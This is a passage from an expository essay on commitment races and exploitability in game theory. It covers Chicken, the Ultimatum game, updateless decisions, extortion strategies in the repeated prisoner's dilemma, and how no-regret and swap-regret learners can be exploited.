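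|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses A | 2, 1 | −2, 2 |
| Player 1 chooses B | 3, 1 | −1, −1 |

Player 1 prefers B whatever player 2 does. Player 2 therefore picks a, which gives her 1 instead of −1, and player 1 gets 3. Suppose player 1 now receives a subsidy of 2 whenever he chooses A. His payoffs from A rise to 4 and 0, so he always prefers A. Player 2 switches to b, which now gives her 2 instead of 1, and player 1 gets 0. The subsidy leaves him 3 units worse off because player 2 no longer has to worry that he will choose B.

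Seeman also proves that this can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game, where improving a player's payoffs never lowers what he gets in equilibrium. Greater ability can hurt a player only when both players have something to lose from a clash, as they do whenever one threatens the other.

Being able to see an opponent's move can have the same effect. *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment* (Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, 2014) considers two firms that each choose how much to produce. If the second firm can't see the first firm's choice, both produce a moderate amount and each earns 6. If it can, and the first firm knows this, the first firm produces more and the second cuts back to avoid flooding the market. The first firm then earns 7 and the second earns 2.

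The second firm loses 4 units because its rival knows that it can see. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer show this by making the first firm uncertain whether the second can see. If the first firm puts the chance at two thirds or less, it produces the moderate amount, and the second firm earns 6 whether or not it can see. At three quarters or more, the first firm produces the larger amount, and the second earns 2 even if it cannot see. An agent may therefore benefit from looking less capable than it is. Seeman suggests that this is why people sometimes pretend to be stupid.

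### Commitments that nobody sees

One of Kokotajlo's readers pointed out that a commitment only works if the other driver sees it, so the victim can defend himself by not looking. If Bob wears a blindfold, and Alice knows it, she gains nothing by throwing out her steering wheel. If both drivers wear blindfolds, neither has a reason to throw out the wheel. The reader added that Bob could carry a scanner that beeps if Alice swerves, so that he could still respond to her driving.

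Kokotajlo replied that wearing a blindfold is itself a kind of commitment, because Bob commits to acting on what he already believes, hoping Alice will notice and adapt. If both drivers do this and each expects the other to swerve, they will crash.

Economists have studied a milder version, in which the second player sees the first player's move imperfectly. In *Commitment and observability in games*, Bagwell (1995) found that even slight errors in observation eliminate the advantage of moving first. Suppose the second firm is certain that its rival will produce the moderate amount, but then a report that is right 99% of the time says the rival has produced more. The second firm will conclude that the report is wrong and ignore it. The rival would therefore earn 4 instead of 6 by producing more, so it has no reason to try.

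Morgan and Várdy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, reach a similar conclusion for many standard games in which looking at the first player's move slightly lowers the second player's payoff. A perfectly rational second player who is already certain of the move won't accept a lower payoff to check it. But Morgan and Várdy also find that commitment regains its value if the players are boundedly rational, for example if they sometimes make mistakes. A commitment that works on a limited agent can therefore fail against an exact maximiser.

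That immunity requires the second player to be completely certain what the first will do. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer think such certainty almost never occurs in practice, because people are always a little unsure about each other's aims and rationality, and so have a reason to look. Bagwell's result also leaves out equilibria in which players randomise. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) shows that if the second player can choose how many resources to spend on observing the first player's move more precisely, there is an equilibrium with randomisation in which commitment keeps its full value.

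*Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) reports a test of Bagwell's prediction on 120 economics students in Berlin. In each pair, the first player could commit to a move that would earn them 4.80 and the second player 2.40 if the second player gave in. If the second player resisted, the first would earn only 1.60 and the second 0.80. Without the commitment, the first would normally earn 3.20 and the second 4.80. A third of the pairs saw each other's moves perfectly, a third received reports that were right 99% of the time, and the rest received reports that were right 90% of the time.

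By the fifth round, 19 of the 20 first players in the 99% group were committing, and 18 of their 19 opponents gave in. In the 90% group, many first players did not commit at first, but 14 of the 20 did in the last round. The students gave in to commitments that Bagwell's perfectly rational players would have ignored.

### Refusing some of the time

In a reply to Kokotajlo, Yudkowsky rejected the whole idea of a commitment race, arguing that such races occur only among agents that respond foolishly to an opponent who seems committed. His example was the Ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and both get nothing if the other player rejects the proposal.

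Suppose there are 10 units to divide, Bob thinks 5 each is fair, and Alice demands 6. Bob accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. Alice then expects slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = 5, so she would have done better to ask for 5. In general, if Bob thinks his opponent's fair share is f and she demands a larger amount x, he accepts with a probability slightly below f/x.

| Alice demands | Bob accepts just under | Alice expects just under | Bob expects about |
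|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Always accepts | Gets 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 83% | 5 | 3.3 |
| 7 | 71% | 5 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 56% | 5 | 0.6 |

Bob responds to Alice's demand in the same way even if she bound herself before he had heard of the game. But once Alice has demanded 6, Bob could take a certain 4, and following the rule by sometimes refusing lowers his expected payoff to 3.3. A forward-looking agent would take the 4. Kokotajlo therefore replied that Yudkowsky's rule isn't consequentialist in the sense he meant. He agreed that agents worthy of the name "rational" would probably handle these cases well, but he wasn't confident that the AI systems people build would.

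Samin's *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* extends the rule to Chicken. With the payoffs above, the drivers could toss a coin to decide who swerves, which is worth 2 to each on average. If Alice instead commits to driving straight, Bob swerves with a probability just below 97.1%, so she gets slightly less than 2 on average (5 × 0.971 − 100 × 0.029 ≈ 1.96). They crash the other 3% of the time, which lowers Bob's expected payoff to about −3.8, compared with −1 if he always swerved.

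The rule can be much more expensive against an outright threat. When Alice demanded $1,000 and had bound herself to press the button if refused, her threat was profitable only if Bob gave in more than a third of the time. To make it unprofitable, he must pay with a probability just below one third. If she has already made the threat, he keeps only about $3,000 on average, instead of the $9,000 he would keep by paying, so the policy is worthwhile only if it deters enough threats.

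A limited agent can follow the rule roughly, provided it errs towards refusing too often. If Bob accepts a demand for 6 90% of the time, Alice expects 5.4 and has a reason to be greedy. If he accepts only 70% of the time, she expects 4.2, so he is safe but loses more deals than necessary. He also needs some idea of what Alice stands to gain. If an agent knows nothing about this, Samin advises it not to give in at all.

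The rule makes a fight less likely when players disagree about what is fair. In the dispute over 100 units, the player who thinks 61.8 is fair for its opponent would accept a demand for 66.7 about 93% of the time, leaving a 7% chance of failure. If the players had bound themselves to punish any excess, a fight would be certain.

However, one participant in the discussion with Kokotajlo argued that Alice could shape Bob's incentives in the same way that his policy is supposed to shape hers. Suppose Alice thinks that 6 is fair for her. If she finds that Bob follows Yudkowsky's rule with 5 as the standard, she could punish him until he would do better by adopting her standard. Yudkowsky answered that sufficiently smart agents wouldn't reward an opponent for being more sophisticated, and that if Alice insisted on trying, it would be her loss. The participant replied that it would also be Bob's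 loss, and asked why most superintelligent systems should settle on Yudkowsky's policy.

Wei Dai, who had worked on the problem on and off since 2009, doubted that Yudkowsky's rule could be generalised. He didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's reasoning about one game into a decision theory, even informally. He thought the solution might be that everyone tries to win the race as cleverly as they can, perhaps with some trading and co-operation. Yudkowsky conceded that he had been describing properties a solution should have, and that he couldn't derive a solution from first principles.

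Repeated offers cause another difficulty. Suppose Alice demands 9 and offers an even split if Bob refuses. If he accepts the 9 about half the time and always accepts the even split, she gets about 7 on average and he gets 3. Samin pointed this out in the comments on his post and suggests that Bob refuse every opening offer and use the random rule only on Alice's final one. Another commenter replied that Alice might improve her offer because she had learned something new, and that Bob can't always tell this from a bargaining tactic.

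A driver who follows the rule must also distinguish threats from natural dangers. He should always swerve for a boulder rolling towards him, since boulders don't respond to incentives. Opponents therefore gain if they can pass for boulders. Samin proposes swerving for natural boulders but standing firm against anything that somebody made boulder-like to influence the driver. This requires the driver to know where the boulder came from.

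### Updateless decisions

Yudkowsky's rule requires Bob to do what he would have planned in advance, even though it no longer benefits him when the time comes. Updateless decision-making is an attempt to justify such choices in general. Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, explains the idea with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, a stranger asks you for $100 and gives you nothing in return. If it lands tails, he pays you $1,000, but only if he predicts you would have paid after heads.

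Before the toss, a commitment to pay is worth ½ × $1,000 − ½ × $100 = $450. After the coin lands heads, paying costs you $100 and gains you nothing. An ordinary expected-value maximiser takes the result into account and refuses. An updateless agent follows the plan that was best given its beliefs before the toss, so it pays even without a prior commitment. For the same reason, it can refuse a threat if refusing was part of the best plan.

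The best plan can differ from the best later choice outside such puzzles too. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) describes researchers and policymakers who choose a rule for acting on data and then want to depart from it once they see the results. It points out the appeal of criteria that select rules that remain best whatever the data show. Bob has no such rule if his best plan is to refuse Alice's threats but his best choice, once she has committed herself, is to pay.

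*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests calling the approach "commitment theory", because it asks a different question from ordinary decision theory. Thinking of it as commitment also explains why it might make commitment races worse. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once, and an agent has to choose the beliefs it will base them on before it has finished thinking.

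Suppose two updateless drivers each start out 97% sure that the other will swerve. Each calculates that driving straight is worth 5 × 0.97 − 100 × 0.03 = 1.85 and that swerving is worth slightly less than zero. Both therefore plan to drive straight whatever they later learn about each other. They crash, although each correctly maximised expected value given its initial beliefs.

Yudkowsky objected that a properly updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because it can learn anything and then respond as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said that the agent must still decide in advance which of its actions should depend on what it learns. Bob can avoid crashes by letting his driving depend on Alice's, but that gives her a reason to commit. Ignoring her driving keeps her from pushing him around, but he may crash. The better policy depends on what he expects other drivers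 to do, so agents with different starting beliefs may choose incompatible policies.

A commenter on Soto's post proposed a compromise in which an agent updates on its own calculations but not on what it observes. Such an agent would never have a reason to stop thinking. Soto replied that other agents might still try to profit from knowing what their opponents will work out, and that an agent might commit before its beliefs had time to converge with everyone else's.

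Soto also doubts that greater intelligence will solve the problem automatically. A more intelligent system will be better at fixed tasks, such as beating a human at Go, but not necessarily at beating a copy of itself. Bargaining is more like playing against a copy, because agents that get better at co-operating may also get better at cheating each other.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, took the opposite view. It proposed that each agent choose a moderate demand before looking at the other's, and commit to a limited punishment if the demands overlap. In one example, two agents each demand 51% of a pie. Each destroys anything the other takes beyond 49%, plus another half a percentage point from the other's share for every point its own final share falls below 51%. Both end up with 47%, so the small overlap destroys 6% of the pie instead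 of all of it.

Four days later the author reported a possibly fatal flaw. An agent might add an exception for opponents who had fixed their demands without knowing about the exception. Those opponents couldn't have been trying to exploit it, so giving in to them would seem to encourage nobody. But if agents reason this way, opponents who don't know about the exception will again benefit from being stubborn. The author still thought the punishment scheme might stop small overlaps from turning into disasters.

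Other work tries to make commitments less dangerous instead of working out who should yield. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu and Subramanian (2025) built a system in which learning agents propose future plans and choose whether to commit to them. When their interests partly conflicted, these agents learned to co-operate faster and earned more reward than agents trained with rival methods. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, published a research agenda on "safe Pareto improvements" in April 2026. These are changes to how agents deal with conflict that leave every side at least as well off, however they bargain. For example, two agents might keep their incompatible demands but agree to settle any clash by a method less destructive than war.

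## Learning rules that follow payoffs

Kokotajlo's argument that forward-looking agents are cowards covers only agents that anticipate consequences. Many limited agents don't. A pricing program, for example, may become more likely to charge whatever price has earned the most so far. It has no model of its rivals, so it can't recognise a threat or a commitment. But it responds to payoffs, so an opponent who controls some of them can steer it.

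### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

The best-known example comes from the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Alice's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Alice defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Over many rounds, each can reward or punish the other's earlier moves. Game theorists had generally assumed that no simple strategy could force an unfair split this way. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that some can.

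Their strategies need only the result of the previous round. A memory-one strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating: after both players cooperated, after only its user did, after only the opponent did, and after neither did. Tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, is (1, 0, 1, 0). A longer memory wouldn't help the opponent, because for any longer-memory strategy, there is a memory-one strategy that would give the memory-one player the same score.

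An extortion strategy sets the four probabilities so that, whatever the opponent does,

sX − P = k(sY − P).

Here sX and sY are the extortioner's and the opponent's average payoffs per round, P is the payoff for mutual defection (1 in the table), and k is a number above 1. If k = 3, Alice's surplus over 1 is always three times Bob's.

One strategy that does this is (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0). The next table shows how it works, with Alice's probabilities written in 26ths.

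| Last round | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff | (Alice's − 1) − 3 × (Bob's − 1) | Alice's chance of cooperating next | Change from her last move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 | 3 | −4 | 22/26 | −4/26 |
| Only Alice cooperated | 0 | 5 | −13 | 13/26 | −13/26 |
| Only Bob cooperated | 5 | 0 | +7 | 7/26 | +7/26 |
| Neither cooperated | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column counts cooperating as 1 and defecting as 0. After mutual cooperation, for example, Alice goes from 1 to 22/26, a change of −4/26. In every row, this change is 1/26 of the number in the fourth column. Over a long game, the changes must average out to zero, because the value always stays between 0 and 1. The fourth column must therefore also average zero, so her surplus is three times his. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2013) give a general proof along these lines in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's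 Dilemma Games*.

Suppose Bob always cooperates. Alice then switches from cooperating to defecting with probability 4/26 and back with probability 7/26, so she cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11. She averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11 = 3.73, and Bob averages (7 × 3)/11 = 1.91. Bob does better than the 1 he would get if both always defected, but Alice's defections raise her average above the 3 that each would get from mutual cooperation and lower his below it.

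### Why following payoffs leads to cooperation

Bob doesn't have to know any of this to end up cooperating. Suppose he cooperates at random in some fraction of rounds and adjusts that fraction according to how well he does. Against Alice's strategy, the long-run averages are as follows.

| Bob cooperates in | Bob's average | Alice's average |
|---|---|---|
| No rounds | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% of rounds | 1.28 | 1.83 |
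| 50% | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| 75% | 1.73 | 3.20 |
| All rounds | 1.91 | 3.73 |

Every increase in cooperation raises Bob's payoff, and raises Alice's three times as much. If Bob merely moves gradually towards higher payoffs for himself, he ends up in the bottom row.

If both are defecting, Bob has to cooperate first, because Alice never cooperates after mutual defection. He has a reason to do so even if he cooperates only once and then goes back to defecting. In the round he cooperates, he gets 0 instead of 1. Alice cooperates in the next round with probability 7/26, and after each round in which she alone cooperates, she does so again with probability 1/2. She therefore cooperates 7/13 times on average before returning to defection, and each time Bob earns 5 instead of 1. His expected gain is 4 × 7/13 − 1, or about 1.15.

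Press and Dyson also simulated a learner playing against an extortioner with k = 5. The learner could adjust all four of its probabilities in small steps, each of which raised its payoff. They show ten runs, which differ in how easily the learner could change each probability. In all ten, the extortioner ended up with the highest possible score, 3.94, and the learner with 1.59. They got the same result in many more runs but did not prove that it always happens.

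Alice can't raise k indefinitely without weakening Bob's incentive. As k grows, her best possible average approaches 4.33 and his approaches 1, which he could get by always defecting.

All of this happens with payoffs between 0 and 5, so it doesn't depend on unbounded utility. Bob can also be exploited without maximising exactly, though exact maximisation wouldn't protect him, because always cooperating is an ideal reasoner's best response too if Alice's strategy is fixed. But an ideal reasoner might suspect that Alice could change her strategy, and refuse to cooperate in the hope that she will lower k. Press and Dyson compare this to the Ultimatum game. A learner that doesn't consider this possibility will never hold out for a better deal, so, as they point out, Alice can set her strategy and leave it running.

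Alice's fixed strategy works like a commitment, but Bob doesn't have to see it, since he learns about it only through his own payoffs. A driver in Chicken could defend himself against a visible commitment by wearing a blindfold, but that wouldn't help Bob.

Bob would avoid this exploitation if he used a cruder learning rule that judged each move only by what it earned in that round. After mutual cooperation, Alice cooperates with probability 11/13, so cooperating again would earn him 2.54 on average and defecting would earn him 4.38. Defecting also earns him more in the next round after every other outcome, so he would learn to defect, and both players would get 1. A learner can be exploited in this way only if it can connect its current behaviour with its payoffs several rounds later.

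Press and Dyson describe another kind of strategy that gives Alice even more control over what Bob learns. It lets her set his average payoff at any level between 1 and 3, whatever he does. For example, if she cooperates with probabilities 0.99, 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 after the four outcomes, his average is 2. By switching slowly between a generous setting and a stingy one, she could reward any habit she wanted him to acquire, even if it had nothing to do with the game.

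### Extortioners among their own kind

Extortioners do badly against each other because neither cooperates after mutual defection, so both end up with a payoff of 1. In *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, Adami and Hintze (2013) show why this prevents extortion from taking over a population in which successful strategies spread. As extortioners become more common, they meet each other more often, so any strategy that earns more than 1 against them can invade.

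They illustrate the general point by matching the strategy that fixes its opponent's score at 2 against win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats its last move after earning 3 or 5 and switches after earning 0 or 1. The score-fixing strategy beats win-stay, lose-shift in every match, by about 2.45 to 2. But it earns only 2 against its own kind, while two win-stay, lose-shift players earn 3 each. In simulations, win-stay, lose-shift drove the score-fixing strategy to extinction from every starting mix they tried.

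*From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* by Stewart and Plotkin (2013) identifies strategies that do spread. Generous strategies use the payoff for mutual cooperation as the baseline for both players, instead of the payoff for mutual defection. Either both players get the full reward for cooperating, or the generous player falls further short of it than the opponent does. Simulated populations of 100 players that started with extortion moved towards generosity. When any memory-one strategy could arise, all but very small populations spent over 100 times as long near the most robust generous strategies as expected by chance.

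These results limit how common extortioners become, but they don't protect a learner that meets one. Both kinds of evolutionary model assume that exploiters must also play against each other, which a single firm facing many customers doesn't have to do. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund modelled this separation with a population of hosts and a population of symbionts living in them, where each population played only against the other. If both evolved at the same speed, neither could extort the other. If the symbionts evolved faster, the hosts eventually became extortioners and took more than 90% of the surplus. The slower side could train the faster one because the faster side was always quick to exploit short-term gains. Within a single population, they found that extortion could do well only with about ten members or fewer, where beating one's neighbour matters more than earning a lot.

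Adami and Hintze also consider players that can recognise their own kind, cooperate with each other and exploit everyone else. Such players can be stable, but Adami and Hintze expect the advantage to be short-lived because opponents would evolve ways to defeat the recognition.

### How people respond to extortioners

People learn from payoffs too, but they also care about fairness. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 biology students in Kiel and Hamburg each play 60 rounds against one of four computer programs. The students did not know what they were playing against or how long the game would last. The strong extortioner used k = 3, as in the example above but with different probabilities, and the mild one used k = 1.5. The other two programs were generous. Against any of the four, a student would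 earn the most by always cooperating.

| Program | Program's average per round |
|---|---|
| Strong extortion | €0.192 |
| Mild extortion | €0.208 |
| Mild generosity | €0.235 |
| Strong generosity | €0.237 |

The extortioners beat their opponents but earned less than the generous programs, because the students cooperated with them in only 34% of rounds, compared with 68% for the generous programs. Cooperation with the generous programs rose from 53% in the first ten rounds to 76% in the last ten. With the extortioners it rose only from 30% to 40%, which could easily be due to chance. A third of the students facing extortioners never cooperated in the last ten rounds.

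A student who cooperated 10 percentage points less often lost 1.1 cents a round and cost the strong extortioner about 2.9 cents. More than half of the students said afterwards that a wish for equality had affected their decisions. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, which reanalysed the experiment in 2021, found that the gap in cooperation was larger between the two strong programs (30% against 70%) than between the two mild ones (40% against 65%). Students therefore cooperated least when earning more money meant accepting the most unequal outcome.

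A later experiment had the opposite result. In *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2015) tested the same two strong programs on 64 students, but told the students they were playing against a computer and let them play 500 rounds.

| | Strong extortion | Strong generosity |
|---|---|---|
| Program's average per round | 2.94 | 2.26 |
| Student's average per round | 1.70 | 2.75 |
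| Student's cooperation rate | 68% | 65% |

The students facing extortion cooperated in 56% of the first 100 rounds and 76% of the last 100. Half of the extortionate programs averaged more than 3 per round, the payoff for mutual cooperation. Xu and colleagues suggest that cooperation took time to learn because defecting always pays more in the current round, as it did for the crude learner above.

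The experiment changed both the information and the number of rounds, so it can't show which mattered more. The information may have mattered because people who believe they face a fixed program have little reason to punish it, since punishment won't change its behaviour and a program can't be unfair in the way a person can. Extra time is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because cooperation was already much higher in the first 100 rounds than in the whole of the German experiment. But the two experiments also used students from different countries, so this comparison is only suggestive.

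When people play the extortioner themselves, their success depends on the situation. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people tried to extort but succeeded only in games with an equilibrium that includes extortion. In other games, their attempts destroyed cooperation. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* reports that 13 of 29 players in a stronger position became extortioners. They averaged 27.1 cents a round, compared with 22.1 for those who didn't, and their partners' average fell from 22.1 to 16.1.

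Resistance doesn't always make extortioners more cooperative either. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, some players could win a €10 bonus for outscoring their partner. Their partners often defected in response to extortion, so before the bonus, extortioners earned less than generous players did. The extortioners still did not become more cooperative, and the bonus more than made up for their losses.

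### Players that do not bend

A player who resists extortion by refusing to cooperate lowers its own payoff, but there are more systematic ways to resist. In *Outlearning extortioners*, Chen and Fu (2023) call a player "unbending" if its fixed strategy makes an extortioner's payoff fall as k rises. The extortioner then does best by setting k as close to 1 as possible, which means an even split.

One example is a generous player whose shortfall from 3 is always twice the opponent's. If Alice uses an extortion strategy against such a player, both rules hold at once:

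sX − 1 = k(sY − 1) and sY − 3 = 2(sX − 3).

For k = 3, the solution is 2.2 for Alice and 1.4 for Bob. The table compares this with what happens if Bob always cooperates.

| k | Alice, if Bob always cooperates | Bob | Alice, if Bob is unbending | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 1.5 | 3.31 | 2.54 | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 2.25 | 2.33 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 1.91 | 2.20 | 1.40 |
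| 10 | 4.13 | 1.31 | 2.05 | 1.11 |

Alice gains by getting greedier if Bob always cooperates, but loses if he is unbending. Being unbending also hurts Bob. If Alice never changes her strategy, he would do better to give in, since at k = 3 he gets 1.40 by being unbending and 1.91 by giving in. Being unbending protects him only if Alice adjusts k to improve her own payoff, in which case she is the learner following payoffs and Bob is training her.

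If both players adapt, the outcome depends partly on who adapts faster. Chen and Fu find that unbending players can adapt quickly and still produce a fair split, as long as they stay somewhat unbending.

The success of extortion also depends on the payoffs. In the standard game, the two players' payoffs total 5 when one cooperates and the other defects, and 2 when both defect. If the first total is lower than the second, an extortioner can lose to its victim. Chen and Fu give an example in which defecting against a cooperator pays 2, mutual cooperation pays 1, mutual defection pays 0 and cooperating against a defector pays −3. In that game, an extortioner always does worse than win-stay, lose-shift, a very simple rule that responds only to its own last payoff.

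Following payoffs can produce an unbending strategy. *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (2024) studies one called PSO Gambler, which a machine-learning search produced by optimising four probabilities. It always cooperates after mutual cooperation, never cooperates after exploiting its opponent, and sometimes cooperates after the other two outcomes. In simulated populations whose members interact with their neighbours, its numbers stayed almost constant even when extortioners raised k, and it limited the damage they did. Such a player is protected because it no longer adapts once it meets an extortioner. A learner that kept following its payoffs during the match could still give in.

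### Regret and no-regret learning

Computer scientists have studied a different family of payoff-following rules in much greater generality. Hartline (2026) reviews this work in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* and notes that sellers on Airbnb, eBay, Amazon and Google Ads already use algorithms to make decisions.

Such rules aim for low regret. Suppose a learner chooses one of several actions in each of n rounds and afterwards finds out what every action would have earned. Its regret is the total that the best single action would have earned, minus what the learner actually earned:

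regret = maxₐ Σᵢ uᵢ(a) − Σᵢ uᵢ(aᵢ),

where uᵢ(a) is the payoff of action a in round i, and aᵢ is the action the learner chose. A no-regret rule is one whose average regret per round falls towards zero as n grows, whatever the payoffs are.

The obvious rule, which always picks the action with the highest total payoff so far, doesn't qualify. Suppose Alice hides a coin in one of two boxes each round, and Bob keeps it if he picks the right box. If he always picks the box that has held more coins so far, she can predict his choice and use the other box. After 100 rounds he has nothing, though he would have found about 50 coins by picking the same box every time. Hartline proves that every rule without a random element has this weakness.

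Adding some randomness removes this weakness. The exponential weights rule gives each action a weight and picks actions with probabilities proportional to their weights. After each round, it multiplies each weight by a factor that is slightly larger for actions that would have earned a higher payoff. With three actions, payoffs between 0 and 1, and 10,000 rounds, its expected regret can be kept to about 0.02 per round. The rule requires no model of the opponent and very little computing power.

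In the prisoner's dilemma, a no-regret learner can't be extorted. Whenever Bob cooperates, he earns at least 1 less than he would have by defecting in the same round. His regret is therefore at least the number of times he has cooperated, so a no-regret rule must make him defect in almost every round. Alice's extortion strategy then earns her about 1 per round.

Bob escapes because regret is calculated as if Alice's moves were fixed, leaving out how his own behaviour affects them. The learner that drifted towards cooperation took that effect into account. But ignoring it also leads a no-regret learner to defect against tit-for-tat, where cooperation would have earned 3 per round.

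### What an opponent can get from a no-regret learner

No-regret learners are still vulnerable in other games. If Alice drives straight in every round of Chicken, Bob loses 1 when he swerves and 100 when he doesn't. A no-regret rule therefore soon makes him swerve almost every time, and Alice averages close to 5 per round.

This is as much as she could get by visibly throwing out her steering wheel. Game theorists call it her Stackelberg value, the highest payoff she can get by publicly committing to a strategy, possibly a randomised one, if Bob then does what is best for him. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves that an opponent can get arbitrarily close to this value per round against any no-regret learner, without knowing which rule it uses. The proof assumes only that each of the learner's actions is sometimes better than any mixture of the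 others. The opponent can do this without a binding commitment, by playing the same strategy for long enough.

The opponent can't do better than that in three situations. The first is a constant-sum game, where whatever one player gains the other loses, as with the coins in the boxes. The second is a game in which the learner has only two actions, such as Chicken or the prisoner's dilemma. The third is a game in which the learner has a stronger guarantee, called no swap regret.

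In other games, an opponent can sometimes do strictly better against a mean-based learner, as Deng and colleagues prove with a small game. Such a learner, for example one using exponential weights, almost never picks an action whose past total payoff is clearly behind the best one. In the version of the game below, Alice chooses the row, and her payoff again comes first.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
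|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

Alice wants to play Bottom while Bob plays Right, which gives her 2. But if Bob expects Bottom, he plays Middle, and she gets −2. Suppose she commits to playing Top with probability p. If p is below 1/2, Bob's best response is Middle. If p is between 1/2 and about 0.91, his best response is Right, which gives her 2 − 4p, at most 0. If p is higher, he plays Left and she gets 0. Her Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

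Suppose they play 1,000 rounds. Alice plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. Bob starts with Left and always picks the action with the highest total so far. A real mean-based learner shifts more gradually, but the difference hardly matters in a long game.

| Rounds | Alice plays | Bob plays | Alice earns | Bob earns | Totals for Left, Middle and Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
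| 1–500 | Top | Left | 0 | 50 | 50, −500, 0 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0 | −50 | 0, −450, 0 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | 900 | 0 | −450, 0, 0 |

Alice averages 0.9 per round instead of 0. In the second half, Middle is Bob's best action in every round, but he doesn't try it because its total is still too low from the first half. Bob's record looks fine by the usual standard, which is regret. He has none, because he earned 0 in total and no single action played in every round would have earned him more.

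An exact maximiser who knew Alice's plan would have played Left for 500 rounds and Middle for the rest. It would have earned 550 and Alice would have lost 1,000, so she would never have tried the plan. The simple learner is more exploitable than an exact maximiser in this game, even though every payoff lies between −2 and 2.

Alice has to plan carefully, because if she kept playing Bottom after round 1,000, Middle would take the lead and she would lose 2 per round. Starting again would also be hard. Left's total payoff would need 4,500 rounds of Top to get back to zero, and until then Bob would play Right and she would lose 2 per round. But she can decide in advance how long to make the two halves, so the total she can take is limited only by the length of the game. Deng and colleagues describe the general problem of finding the best plan against a mean-based learner, but leave open how to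 solve it and whether a computer always could.

### How swap regret protects a learner

Ordinary regret didn't reveal Bob's mistake because it only compares his earnings with what he would have earned by playing one action throughout. For each action, swap regret measures how much more he would have earned by replacing it with some other action in all the rounds where he used it. If Bob had replaced Right with Middle, he would have earned 450 more, so his swap regret is 450, or 0.45 per round.

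A learner has no swap regret if this average also falls towards zero. Deng and colleagues prove that nobody can average more than the Stackelberg value against such a learner in the long run. Hartline explains that Alice's plan fails because such a learner in effect keeps a separate record for the rounds in which it played each action. When Bob switches to Right, he starts a fresh record, and after a few rounds of Bottom that record shows that Middle is better. He doesn't have to wait for Middle to make up its losses from the first half.

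This protection doesn't require Bob to understand Alice or to calculate exactly. He can turn any no-regret rule into one with no swap regret by running a copy of it for each action and combining the copies' recommendations. The main drawback is slower learning. But the protection only stops Alice from getting more than her Stackelberg value. In Chicken, she still gets close to 5 by always driving straight, just as she would against an exact maximiser who saw her commit.

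Low swap regret is also necessary to guarantee that an opponent gets little more than the Stackelberg value. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) proves that if a learning rule can accumulate swap regret of R over some series of payoffs, there is a game in which an opponent can get at least R/2 more than the Stackelberg value in total. How much more an opponent can gain from a learner than it could by ordinary commitment therefore depends on the rule's swap regret.

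Even a small amount of regret can let an opponent gain a lot. Suppose Bob chooses between Left and Right. If Alice plays Up, Left gives her 1 and him 0, while Right gives her 0 and him 0.01. If she plays Down, both get nothing. A careful maximiser plays Right whenever Up is possible, so her Stackelberg value is 0. But if Alice plays Up half the time, Left lowers Bob's expected payoff by only 0.005 per round. If he ignores differences that small, he may play Left, which gives her an average of 0.5. Hartline uses this game to show that an opponent's extra profit can take a very long time to disappear, even if the learner's swap regret is falling towards zero.

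Stronger conditions are necessary in what economists call Bayesian games, where the learner has private information, such as how much a buyer values each item. Suppose a buyer values each new item at 1 or 2 with equal probability. No fixed price earns the seller more than 1 per item on average, although the buyer values the items at 1.5 on average. Hartline describes a 2018 result by Braverman and colleagues, who showed that a seller can take the full value from a mean-based buyer by changing the terms of sale over time.

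Using a separate no-swap-regret rule for each possible value doesn't solve this. Mansour and colleagues give an example in which an opponent can still average more than the Stackelberg value per round. They define a stricter standard, polytope swap regret, that rules this out. It considers complete plans that specify an action for every situation, rather than treating each situation separately. They suspect that no weaker standard would be enough, but have not proved it. According to Hartline's review, games in which players take turns also require more than low swap regret.

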